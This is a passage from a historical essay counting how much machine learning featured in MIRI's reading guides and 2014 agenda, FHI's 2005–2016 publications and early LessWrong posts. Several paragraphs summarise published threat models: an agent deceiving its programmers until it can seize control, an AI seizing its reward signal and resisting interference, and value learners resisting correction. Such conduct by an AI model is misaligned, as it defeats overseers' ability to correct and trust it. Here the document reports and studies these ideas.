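Machine learning is one of the list's 22 subjects, or 5 percent, and counting artificial intelligence as well raises the share to 9 percent. Both figures understate how much the list would have helped someone who wanted to do machine learning. Helm recommends linear algebra partly because machine learning requires it, and he calls probability the foundation of the modern field. A student who finished the list would have known linear algebra, probability, Bayesian statistics, algorithms and numerical analysis, which was respectable preparation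 for machine learning research in 2013.

Below the table, Helm tells readers to look into four more subjects, including deep learning. He probably added this line after the post first appeared. One early commenter complained that the list had nothing on game theory, and a colleague of Helm's explained that the two of them had left out formal epistemology for lack of a good textbook. The line now includes both subjects, so it seems it wasn't there when those people commented. LessWrong users were linking to the post by 15 January 2013, but it calls the institute MIRI, a name announced on 30 January, so somebody has edited it since then. The mention of deep learning can't be dated. If Helm did write it in January 2013, he was paying close attention, because Geoffrey Hinton's team had won the image recognition contest only three months earlier.

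Readers raised many objections, but none asked for more machine learning. Their longest argument was about programming languages. One reader with a computer science degree thought a cursory understanding of machine learning, artificial intelligence and several other subjects was probably enough at that stage, and suggested a course in cryptography instead, because thousands of researcher-years spent on provable security show how far mathematical proof can get. Richard Loosemore, who had published on the subject, objected to the emphasis on mathematics altogether. He expected a stable AI's motivation system to consist of a huge number of weak constraints acting together, and expected that nobody would ever be able to prove such a system friendly.

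### Soares's research guide

MIRI announced Soares's guide as a replacement for Helm's list, which appeared on MIRI's website as "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers". In the guide's November 2014 version, Soares described MIRI's research as "primarily in mathematics" and added that many people expected it to be software engineering or machine learning. He explained that even with unlimited computing power and a good understanding of intelligence, nobody would know how to specify an AI that reliably did good. MIRI therefore looked for solutions that assumed unlimited (but finite) computing power. Soares didn't think anyone could run such solutions, but he hoped they would show which questions a practical design had to answer.

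The guide begins with four basic subjects: set theory, computation and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models. It then covers six research areas and ends with seven optional tools, such as topology and category theory. Two of the six areas, value learning and the study of learners that are part of their own environment, are about idealised learning agents and so would count under the middle rule. Soares called value learning the problem that dominated public discussion but said MIRI found it "somewhat less approachable" than many others. None of the seven readings he suggested on it, including Dewey's paper, is about a trained system.

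Machine learning's share of the guide isn't quite zero, because the guide includes the textbook on graphical models by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman. A graphical model represents each variable as a point, with lines between the variables that depend on each other, so that a person or program can work out, for example, how much a wet lawn raises the probability of rain. Soares recommended the book for reasoning with a model that one already has, but it also explains how to fit such models to data, and many machine learning courses have used it. A reader who worked through the whole book would have learned some machine learning.

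Besides machine learning, Soares dropped Helm's recommendations on functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing and parallel computing. When a reader asked why the guide had no AI textbook, Soares said that he and Helm had used different criteria. Before MIRI turned to technical questions, Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful or at least somewhat relevant. Soares listed only what a reader needed in order to understand MIRI's current research. He thought it was nice to know what modern AI could do, but that it had little relevance to the open problems. He gave the example of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of the situation a reinforcement learner faces, and wrote that knowing how they worked was useful but not really necessary.

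That answer is a reason to believe that the guide didn't leave the subject out by oversight. Days after publishing the guide, a MIRI researcher confirmed that one could follow all of MIRI's active research without knowing reinforcement learning. He said in the same discussion that he had studied modern AI theory, so he was not ignorant of the field.

### The technical agenda

MIRI announced its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They discuss six topics and set out 15 open problems, calling 14 technical and one philosophical.

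| Topic | Open problems | Where learning comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | 2 | Ideal learners, with one remark on reinforcement learning |
| Decision theory | 2 | Nowhere |
| Logical uncertainty | 2 | Nowhere |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 2 | Nowhere |
| Error tolerance | 3 | One remark on agents that learn values |
| Value learning | 4 | Three of the four problems |

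Soares and Fallenstein start with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them over many rounds, to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this trick. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing isn't enough for a system that might be smarter than its designers, who also need a formal understanding of why it should work. They use the experiment to motivate theoretical work and don't propose any more like it.

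Their first topic, realistic world-models, is about idealized learning. Solomonoff induction assumes a predictor outside its environment that only receives observations from it, so Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define the right problem for a learner inside the world. They also mention reinforcement learning once, to say that punishing an agent for trying to seize control would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it had a decisive advantage. They support this claim about training by citing Bostrom's book, not any result from a reinforcement learner.

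Learning is absent from the next three topics in MIRI's research agenda. It comes up briefly under error tolerance, where MIRI argues that an agent designed to learn values by observing people would still have a reason to resist any change to how it learns, including one that would fix a flaw.

Nearly all the machine learning, in the ordinary sense, in the research agenda is in its section on value learning, which describes three open problems. The first is how to build a detailed model of the world from sense data in a form that lets people identify the things they care about. The second is how a system could notice what its training data leave out, such as machines that only imitate happiness, and ask its operators about it. The third is how to model a human operator well enough to work out what the operator wants. For this third problem, the agenda calls inverse reinforcement learning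 "a good start" and cites a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented in 2000, its only citation of a machine learning conference paper. Soares used several of the same examples a month later in *The Value Learning Problem*.

Three problems out of 15 is 20 percent. Adding the problem of the learner inside the world, which is formal work on an ideal learner, makes it 27 percent. Both figures are higher than the 11 percent that the widest rule gives in the main count of MIRI's papers. So learning made up a somewhat larger share of the work MIRI planned than of the work it published, although stating an open problem takes much less work than writing a paper about it. However, the phrase "machine learning" appears only in the references, as part of the conference's name, and neural networks don't come up.

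### Why MIRI chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein expected people to ask why so much of the agenda was about decision theory and logical uncertainty. They conceded that this work sounded to some people like general AI theory. They began their answer with the four tests they had used to choose topics.

For its research agenda, MIRI wanted problems on which someone could make progress immediately, without a working design for a very intelligent machine. It avoided crowded subjects such as program verification, which the agenda calls crucial but leaves to the many people already studying it. It preferred work that would help people make AI safe over work that would mainly make it more capable. It also looked for problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. A machine with a reason to manipulate its makers can't be trusted to design the method for correcting it. Researchers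 could leave computer vision and language processing for later, because almost any intelligent machine would have reason to improve its own abilities in those areas.

These tests would have kept most machine learning research off the agenda in 2014, whatever MIRI thought of the field, because that research was crowded and mostly aimed at making systems more capable. MIRI was small and had good reason to work on what others neglected. But the tests don't exclude research on the safety of learning systems, which was neither crowded nor aimed at capability. The value learning problems passed all four tests, so the tests don't explain why MIRI gave most of its effort to the other topics.

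Part of the argument about delegation has also become dated. It was based on the assumption that a machine would pick up language along the way, but the first broadly capable AI systems were language models, and much of today's research on controlling AI consists of experiments on them. The point about correction has held up better, because people who use one AI system to help check another still need a reason to trust the checker.

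### The argument about chess

The sharpest criticism of Soares's guide came from a commenter who was writing a general AI in his spare time, around a job and a family. He called himself MIRI's nightmare scenario and said he cared enough to follow the institute's work but still found it of no use to him. He argued that every real AI program makes simplifications so that it can run on real hardware, and that if one of them breaks an assumption behind a safety theory, the theory doesn't apply to the program. Researchers therefore need to know which simplifications programmers actually make, he said, and the guide should at least include the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

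Soares answered with the example of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. It would list every legal move and every reply until each line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards, counting a position as won if any move led to a position lost for the opponent, until it had a result for the opening position. No computer can finish the calculation, but it defines what practical programs approximate. Soares said Shannon needed no knowledge of the game-playing programs of 1950 to do this. Building the machine that beat Garry Kasparov took another half century and a great deal of practical knowledge. Soares expected AI safety to need such knowledge eventually, but said "we just aren't there yet."

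He and Fallenstein use the same comparison in the agenda, with Edgar Allan Poe as the contrast. In an 1836 essay on a famous chess-playing automaton, Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but that no move in chess does. Poe was intelligent and careful, but he lacked the idea of a tree of possible games. Soares thought that everyone was in Poe's position on general intelligence.

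The programmer replied with a result from the textbook he wanted on the list. If a search offers b choices at every step and the goal is k steps away, searching from the start means examining about b^k paths. Searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 paths instead of a million. He argued that MIRI was searching only from the theoretical end and should also have started from designs that people could build. Far fewer designs can be built than work on paper, so a purely theoretical search could easily end far from any buildable design.

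Soares said this misunderstood MIRI's work. He said MIRI wasn't yet looking for designs, because nobody could define the safe behaviour that a design should produce. That is a fair reply to the mathematical argument, since searching backwards requires a known goal, but it doesn't address the worry that theorists might define the goal in terms that no real system fits.

Kaj Sotala, whose paper on concept learning appeared soon afterwards, put that worry more carefully. He had some sympathy with Soares, but pointed out that Shannon already knew a lot about chess, such as that two players take turns moving pieces on a board. If Shannon had looked for a method of winning any game, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Sotala then imagined MIRI spending years defining safety for agents that maximise expected utility, while practical AI research showed that this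 was the wrong way to describe decision-making. MIRI's results would then be worthless without MIRI knowing it. The scenario was plausible, since Soares himself said elsewhere in the discussion that there was about a 15 percent chance that the expected utility framework wouldn't be good enough.

Soares agreed that researchers had to understand computation and logic. But he thought modern AI textbooks mostly contained tricks for getting good behaviour out of narrow systems, so they were more like the programming techniques of 1950 than the rules of chess. He also argued, more modestly, that it would be nice to try several approaches at once, but MIRI had only three full-time researchers and had picked one approach, which readers could follow without knowing modern AI. Other people, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, were looking at approaches that used more of modern AI.

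The size of the staff explains why MIRI pursued a single approach, but three people could equally well have worked on learning systems. Staff size is also a weak reason for leaving a textbook off a reading list, since listing one takes no research time. Soares seems to have accepted this, because he apologised to the programmer for leaving the book out and said he might add it. MIRI put it back near the end of the guide.

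### How far the comparison holds

Shannon's paper is a worse example for Soares than it first appears. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied perfect play in chess in 1913. Shannon quickly dismisses the perfect method because there are something like 10^120 lines of play to consider. Most of his paper is about what a real computer could do instead. He suggests looking a few moves ahead and then scoring the position, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus adjustments for things like weak pawns. He took these values from what chess players already knew, and he considered how to divide the work into routines for a general-purpose computer.

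Shannon worked on both the ideal solution and a practical approximation in the same paper, which is close to what the programmer was asking MIRI to do. Soares is right, though, that Shannon had no strong chess programs to learn from.

Chess also has a definition of winning. Soares and Fallenstein knew this was a difference, and in a way it was their point, because MIRI was looking for an equivalent definition of success. In any field, it is good to have a precise idea of success before building something powerful, but studying agents with unlimited computing power isn't necessarily the best way to find one. One reader of the guide had a friend in graduate school who wrote down axioms for an idealised physical theory and proved that it had many useful properties. The friend's adviser then showed that only a trivial theory satisfied the axioms. The same reader observed that real problems are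 often easier than general ones, because their particular constraints give people something to exploit.

After Soares and Fallenstein published the agenda, one critic said in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* that having even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Mark Friedenbach said bridges and aircraft were better analogies than chess, because engineers knew the basic laws of physics but materials and airflow were so complicated that they had to build and test as they went. He added that human intelligence, the only general intelligence anyone has seen, appears to be a collection of learned heuristics, so there may be no ideal solution for it to approximate.

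Soares conceded that flight had needed experiments both before the theory, to find out which questions to ask, and after it. He also agreed that a prototype of a general AI would be immensely valuable. But no such prototype existed, and he didn't think practical systems in 2014 were close enough to general AI for work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. He wrote that going further would take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks".

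By this point Soares's position depended less on the chess analogy than on a forecast about existing systems, and the forecast was partly right. The systems Friedenbach wanted MIRI to study were CogPrime, LIDA, ACT-R, SOAR and NARS, most of which combine separate components for memory, reasoning and learning in a design that people worked out in advance. None of them led to today's general-purpose AI systems, so MIRI would have gained little by following his advice. Soares was also literally correct that adding layers to neural networks would not be enough, because today's systems also required new architectures and enormous amounts of data. But those systems are neural networks descended directly from the ones researchers were training in 2014, so experiments on the 2014 networks had a much better chance of being relevant than he thought.

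His timelines made this a risky bet. He told the programmer that he was 95 percent confident general AI would arrive between 5 and 150 years later, with an average of about 50 years. He didn't want a strategy that failed half the time, so he said MIRI ought to work to a schedule of 20 to 30 years. The sooner general AI arrives, the more likely it is to resemble what researchers already have, so anyone preparing for the early end of that range had more reason than most to study existing methods.

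### What MIRI added afterwards

The version of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* now on MIRI's website is misleading as a record of what the guide recommended in 2014. The current version lists machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence among the basics. For machine learning, it recommends Andrew Ng's online course or, for readers who prefer theory, the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. Soares had once said that modern AI had little relevance to MIRI's open problems, but the guide now describes knowledge of the field as important for putting MIRI's work in context.

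MIRI added the textbooks on statistics and machine learning after the middle of 2015, but it is less clear when it added Ng's course. MIRI states that it included statistics to help people contribute to its 2016 machine learning agenda. In a note from September 2016, it also told readers that the guide covers only agent foundations and referred them to the newer agenda for the rest. The prerequisites changed because MIRI started different research, not because it concluded that its existing research had required machine learning all along.

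In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on the new programme for at least a year. By August, according to a strategy update from MIRI (2016), five people were working on it, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI. At least six others were working on the older topics. Soares expected only modest progress on machine learning that year because the programme was so new, but he hoped for advances on the older topics as important as those of 2015.

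The new agenda kept part of the 2014 one. Taylor and colleagues organise it around error tolerance and value specification, terms they take from Soares and Fallenstein. These topics had been the last two parts of the 2014 agenda and contained 7 of its 15 problems. The new agenda dropped the larger part, on decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-modification. One of the old problems, noticing what the training data leave out, had been a single paragraph near the end of the 2014 document. It became the first of the eight new research areas, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduces it as a question about how to train machine learning systems to notify people of ambiguous cases.

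MIRI had therefore identified some of the right problems by the end of 2014, but it had nobody whose main job was to work on them using machine learning researchers' methods. By mid-2016 the wider field was moving in the same direction. *New paper* compares MIRI's agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published in June 2016. MIRI had announced its own programme about seven weeks earlier, so it wasn't simply copying them.

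Taylor also gave a talk about the agenda to a general audience that August. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* lists the six difficulties the talk covered, such as judging actions that are hard to evaluate and avoiding harmful side effects. It also includes the slides, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), which begin by assuming that future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning and that general AI might come soon. Less than two years before, Soares had thought the first assumption unlikely enough to leave machine learning out of the guide.

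## The Future of Humanity Institute's output, 2005 to 2015

FHI wrote about many more subjects than MIRI did, and in its early years it published almost nothing on AI. Of the 181 titles on its publication list dated 2005 to 2015, 35 (19 percent) are about AI. Excluding three works that Owain Evans did as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), machine learning makes up 2 percent of all output on the narrow count and 4 percent on the wide count, or 9 percent and 22 percent of the AI output. More than half of the works in the wide count date from 2015, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off year.

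### What records survive

The fullest record is the Future of Humanity Institute's publication page, which has 192 entries dated 2005 to 2015. Eleven of them repeat another entry's title, usually because a paper came out in two places. Staff seem to have compiled much of the record at one time. On one page of search results for "artificial intelligence" on FHI's website, every entry was posted on 16 December 2015, and the same paper on AI arms races appears three times.

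The list is also incomplete. FHI's first achievements report listed 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books for November 2005 to July 2007, not counting reprints. Sandberg (2024) repeats these totals in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The publication page has only 61 different titles for all of 2005, 2006 and 2007, so at least 27 of the 88 works are missing.

Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, wrote this history when the institute closed, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He cites at least ten works from before 2016 that aren't on the publication page, including a paper on spreading life between galaxies and several on drugs that might strengthen or weaken love. None of these is about machine learning, so their absence from the page probably makes machine learning's share of FHI's output look slightly too large.

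According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI published three annual or achievement reports covering the years up to 2010 and apparently none for 2011 to 2015, when it turned to AI.

The publication page also includes work that FHI didn't really produce. About 20 entries are by Robin Hanson, who was only an associate. Others are whole books to which someone at FHI contributed a chapter. Removing Hanson's entries would raise machine learning's share by less than one percentage point.

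### From human enhancement to AI

The next table gives each of the 181 titles one subject, mostly judged from the title. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Anthropics is the study of what people can infer from their own existence as observers. Brain emulation means copying a brain's structure into software so that the software thinks as the brain did.

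| Subject | 2005–2010 | 2011–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human enhancement and life extension | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| AI | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Ethics and global health | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Prediction markets, epistemology, decision theory | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Anthropics and the simulation argument | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Brain emulation and digital minds | 4 | 2 | 6 |
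| Other | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| All | 109 | 72 | 181 |

The share of titles about AI rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 2010 to 42 percent in 2011 to 2015, while the share about human enhancement fell from 37 percent to 3 percent. Two of the five early AI titles are Evans's student work, so people at FHI wrote only three papers on AI in the first six years, and one of those was a reprint of a paper Bostrom had published in 2003.

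Funding partly explains FHI's early choice of topics. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in these years, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. By 2011 FHI's most cited article was Bostrom and Sandberg's paper on improving human thinking with drugs and other methods.

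FHI began to focus more on AI around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Bostrom's early manuscript circulated and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Most of the AI papers from these years are still philosophy or forecasting. Their topics include whether high intelligence in a machine is compatible with any goal, how to confine an AI that only answers questions, and why past predictions about AI failed. MIRI authors co-wrote several of them.

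### Machine learning's share

Six titles meet the narrow rule, but Evans did three of them at MIT. *Learning Structured Preferences*, a 2010 conference paper by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, gives MIT addresses for all of them. The other two are a 2009 paper on inferring whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another, and Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis. FHI listed all three works because Evans later worked there, so they are better evidence of whom it recruited than of what it was doing in 2009.

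The best known of the remaining three is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which American jobs computers could take over. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a standard classifier on those labels, and used it to score 702 occupations. Sandberg calls the resulting claim, that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, widely cited and misunderstood. The paper uses machine learning, but to answer a question in economics. It also came from a related programme at the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that housed FHI, so a strict count could exclude it.

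The second is Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* (2015), about a reinforcement learning method in which an agent behaves one way while estimating how well it would do by behaving another way. Armstrong asks when those estimates converge to the correct values. The third is a 2015 workshop paper on inferring preferences, by Evans and two colleagues at Stanford.

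The middle count adds Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which is about an AI that is still learning its values. Such an AI has a reason to interfere with that learning. Suppose a robot currently likes tidying and expects that asking its owner a question will make it prefer cooking. It avoids asking because it would then tidy less, which is worse by its current values. Armstrong works out when this happens and describes an agent without this motive.

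Three more titles, including *Superintelligence*, are only in the wide count. Another, Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), argues that designing good rewards gets harder as learning systems become more general. The third, a 2015 technical report by Eric Drexler, considers compressing a very capable learning system into a short description so that people could use its abilities more safely.

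| Output counted | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without Evans's MIT work (178) | 3 (2%) | 4 (2%) | 7 (4%) |
| AI only, without Evans's MIT work (32) | 3 (9%) | 4 (13%) | 7 (22%) |
| All, as listed (181) | 6 (3%) | 7 (4%) | 10 (6%) |
| AI only, as listed (35) | 6 (17%) | 7 (20%) | 10 (29%) |

MIRI worked almost entirely on AI, so its shares of 0, 7 and 11 percent are best compared with shares of FHI's AI output alone. FHI's shares were higher on all three counts, but there are few papers, and two fewer would remove most of the difference on the middle count.

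FHI's technical reports are a useful check because the series is complete. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 13 reports from 2008 to 2015. Four are about AI, but only Drexler's is in any of the three counts, so the share is zero on the narrow and middle counts and 8 percent on the wide one. However, FHI used the series for papers that were too short, technical or unusual for a journal. A researcher with results on a learning method would have sent them to a conference instead, as Evans did.

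The publication page also lists some older papers on neural networks. Before he joined FHI, Sandberg built network models of how the brain stores memories, one of which had a rule for learning new items gradually. These papers date from 2000 to 2003 and are mainly about brains, so they don't affect the count. But they show that from early 2006 FHI employed someone who had worked with neural networks.

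### How *Superintelligence* treats learning

*Superintelligence* has fifteen chapters and about 260 pages of main text. Neural networks and reinforcement learning come up mainly in chapters 1, 2, 8 and 12. By a rough estimate, they take up less than a tenth of the text, even counting the passages on value learning.

In the short history of AI that opens *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how neural networks regained popularity in the 1980s, once researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers. He explains that these networks could generalise from examples where hand-written rules failed. He presents them as one of several families of statistical methods and doesn't single them out as the likely route to general AI. In chapter 2 he writes that any generally intelligent system would need the ability to learn as part of its core design, and that this ability could not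 be added later. Critics who say the book considers only hand-coded machines are therefore wrong.

Bostrom discusses reinforcement learning mostly as a danger. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise its reward signal. Once the AI understands its situation well enough, it takes control of the signal and sets it to the maximum. It remains dangerous after that because it has reason to gather resources and stop anyone from interfering with the signal.

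Bostrom returns to the subject in chapter 12, which reviews ways to give an AI good values and spends only about a page on reinforcement learning. He argues that a reinforcement learner may seem to acquire new values as it learns, but its final goal stays the same and it is only getting better at estimating which situations lead to reward. He judges the approach unpromising, though he allows that it could be one part of a safe system if something else set the system's goals. Alex Turner disputes Bostrom's argument.

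Value learning gets several times as much space. Bostrom considers it potentially promising and explains it with a formula, adapted from Dewey's 2011 paper, for an agent that weighs possible goals by their probability. The book belongs in the wide count because value learning is one of Bostrom's main proposals for controlling a superintelligent AI.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous because high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and one AI might improve fast enough to overpower everyone else. He means these claims to hold for an AI built by any method, including brain emulation, so a reader in 2014 could judge them without knowing how to train a neural network.

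Bostrom's examples are less general. In one, the designers give an AI the final goal of making people smile, and it paralyses people's faces into permanent grins. This assumes that someone writes down a goal and the AI pursues exactly that. Training a neural network doesn't put a written goal into it, and what it ends up pursuing depends on its data and how it generalises. The result might be better or worse than in his scenario, but it is a different problem, and he says little about it.

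### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Evans's work in 2015 was much closer to ordinary machine learning research. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from a weakness in earlier methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Those methods usually assume that people choose the best option, apart from random errors. But someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit isn't making random errors, and a program built on that assumption will infer that the person simply values smoking.

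They therefore model two systematic departures from ideal choice. One is false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth U after a delay of d is valued at only U/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k equal to 1 and d in days, a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at $55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person values them at about $3.23 and $3.44 and chooses to wait for the $110. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

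People's plans depend on whether they foresee this change. In the paper's example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets near it. She is "Naive" because she assumed she would weigh her options the same way later as she did at the start. Beth has similar tastes but is "Sophisticated". She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

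Each simulated person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected value as that person sees it and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when α is zero, and when α is 1, an action worth 2 units more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. Given an observed walk, the program calculates how probable that walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, α and type of planner, then uses Bayes' rule to give each combination a probability.

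The program infers from Alice's walk alone that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not much more, because she didn't keep going. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

Evans and colleagues tested the program by comparing it with people. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the café, then rated explanations of the two walks. They gave the highest scores to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence, and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three explanations highest.

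The third experiment is the weakest. Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, with a detour on the café trip. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59 percent, and 54 percent of the people agreed. An even split is within the reported 7-point margin of error, so the result suggests that many people, though not necessarily most, infer a preference for the less frequent choice.

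All the walks were invented, so the program didn't learn from anyone's real decisions, and it didn't use a neural network. It still belongs in the narrow count because it extends inverse reinforcement learning and fits a model to observed choices with methods that preference-learning researchers were using at the time. MIRI had listed modelling a human operator as an open problem in its agenda a year earlier, and this program was a small working attempt at part of that problem.

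The companion workshop paper also covers people who plan by rough simulation, people who look only a short way ahead, and people who procrastinate. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the paper shows that a program that assumes people choose ideally can make arbitrarily large mistakes about what such people want. Kumar writes that Evans held the FHI-Amlin fellowship, named after a reinsurance company that was funding FHI to study risk models. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that made its first AI safety grants in 2015, funded the work on preferences with a grant of $227,212.

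### DeepMind and the cut-off year

FHI and DeepMind were in contact from at least January 2011, when Hassabis spoke in Oxford, but they published nothing together before 2016. Their first joint paper was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau. The Oxford Martin School announced it on 8 June 2016 in *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety*, a few weeks before Armstrong and Orseau presented the paper at a conference in New York.

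If a delivery robot earns reward for each parcel and people keep stopping it before it reaches a busy road, it may learn that roads bring no reward, or that it does better when it avoids the people with the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn as if nobody had interrupted it. They proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, already meets their definition of safe interruption, because it estimates the value of the best course of action even when the agent is doing something else. Another standard method, Sarsa, needs a small change. Armstrong's 2015 paper concerns the same separation between what an agent does and what it learns about, so he was working on the underlying mathematics before the joint paper appeared.

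According to Timelines Wiki, it is unclear when the collaboration began. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says in its 2016 annual review that it strengthened the relationship that year, which implies that some joint work was already under way. By then, researchers from the two organisations were meeting weekly and holding monthly seminars. FHI was also sending people to the main machine learning conferences and running internships, as part of its strategy of "deeper integration with the wider ML community".

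The publication page reflects the same change. The next table leaves out Evans's MIT work.

| Years | Titles | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2014 | 160 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) |
| 2015 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) | 4 (22%) |
| 2016 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 5 (28%) | 5 (28%) |

The only title in the narrow count before 2015 is the study of employment. On that count, FHI had produced no papers by the end of 2014 on making learning systems safe with the methods then in use, and two by the end of 2015. A third, by Evans and his colleagues on inconsistent agents, was accepted in the autumn of 2015 and went online that December, but FHI dates it to 2016, when Evans presented it at a conference. Counting it under 2015 would raise the narrow share for that year to 16 percent and lower the share for 2016 to 6 percent.

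## What LessWrong posts were about, 2009 to 2015

Machine learning was a minor subject on LessWrong before 2016. Users have tagged only nine posts from 2009 to 2015 as being about machine learning, and none of the 100 posts from two sample weeks has a title that is plainly about it. On a list of 202 articles from 2012, about 3 percent are about machine learning. These figures are rougher than those for MIRI and FHI because nobody kept a complete record by subject. Most of the posts that discussed machine learning drew few comments, but one in June 2015 drew many.

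### The machine learning tag

LessWrong's *Machine Learning (ML)* page lists several hundred posts that people have filed under that subject. In a copy of the page from April 2025, only 16 of those posts date from before 2016.

| Date | Author | Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2007 | Yudkowsky | "Inductive Bias" | 39 | 24 |
| Oct 2007 | Yudkowsky | The "Outside the Box" Box | 94 | 51 |
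| Aug 2008 | Yudkowsky | Magical Categories | 74 | 142 |
| Nov 2008 | Yudkowsky | Worse Than Random | 46 | 102 |
| Nov 2008 | Yudkowsky | The Weighted Majority Algorithm | 23 | 96 |
| Nov 2008 | Yudkowsky | Selling Nonapples | 76 | 78 |
| Nov 2008 | Yudkowsky | Logical or Connectionist AI? | 46 | 26 |
| Jul 2009 | Daniel Burfoot | Link: Interview with Vladimir Vapnik | 22 | 7 |
| Aug 2009 | Phil Goetz | The Machine Learning Personality Test | 31 | 34 |
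| Jul 2011 | Kaj Sotala | Computer improves its Civilization II gameplay by reading the manual | 49 | 5 |
| Jul 2011 | Scott Alexander | Connectionism: Modeling the mind with neural networks | 60 | 20 |
| Dec 2014 | JonahS | Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility | 37 | 18 |
| Apr 2015 | Kaj Sotala | Concept Safety: Producing similar AI-human concept spaces | 51 | 45 |
| Jun 2015 | Jacob Cannell | Word-vector based system achieves human parity in verbal IQ tests | 17 | 8 |
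| Jun 2015 | Jacob Cannell | The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine | 201 | 171 |
| Jul 2015 | Stuart Armstrong | Examples of AI's behaving badly | 41 | 41 |

Yudkowsky wrote his seven posts for Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed, which leaves nine from LessWrong's first seven years. Only the post on romantic compatibility promises results from training a program, so it is the only one of the nine that clearly belongs in the narrow count, and it is unrelated to AI safety. Three of the other eight are links to news or an interview.

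The sample weeks below suggest that people wrote about 2,000 posts a year or more. At that rate, the nine tagged posts would be fewer than one in a thousand.

That figure is certainly too low, because people added the tags years later. Sotala's post of April 2015, for instance, also has the tag "Outer Alignment", a term researchers introduced in 2019. People tagging thousands of old posts probably started with the ones that were still being read and missed many of the rest.

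The tag missed relevant posts from 2012, a year with no tagged posts. *Less Wrong/2012 Articles*, a page on LessWrong's old wiki, lists 202 articles from that year. Five are by a contributor called royf, who wrote a series introducing reinforcement learning. A sixth, Jacob Steinhardt's *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, compares two schools of statistics that machine learning researchers draw on.

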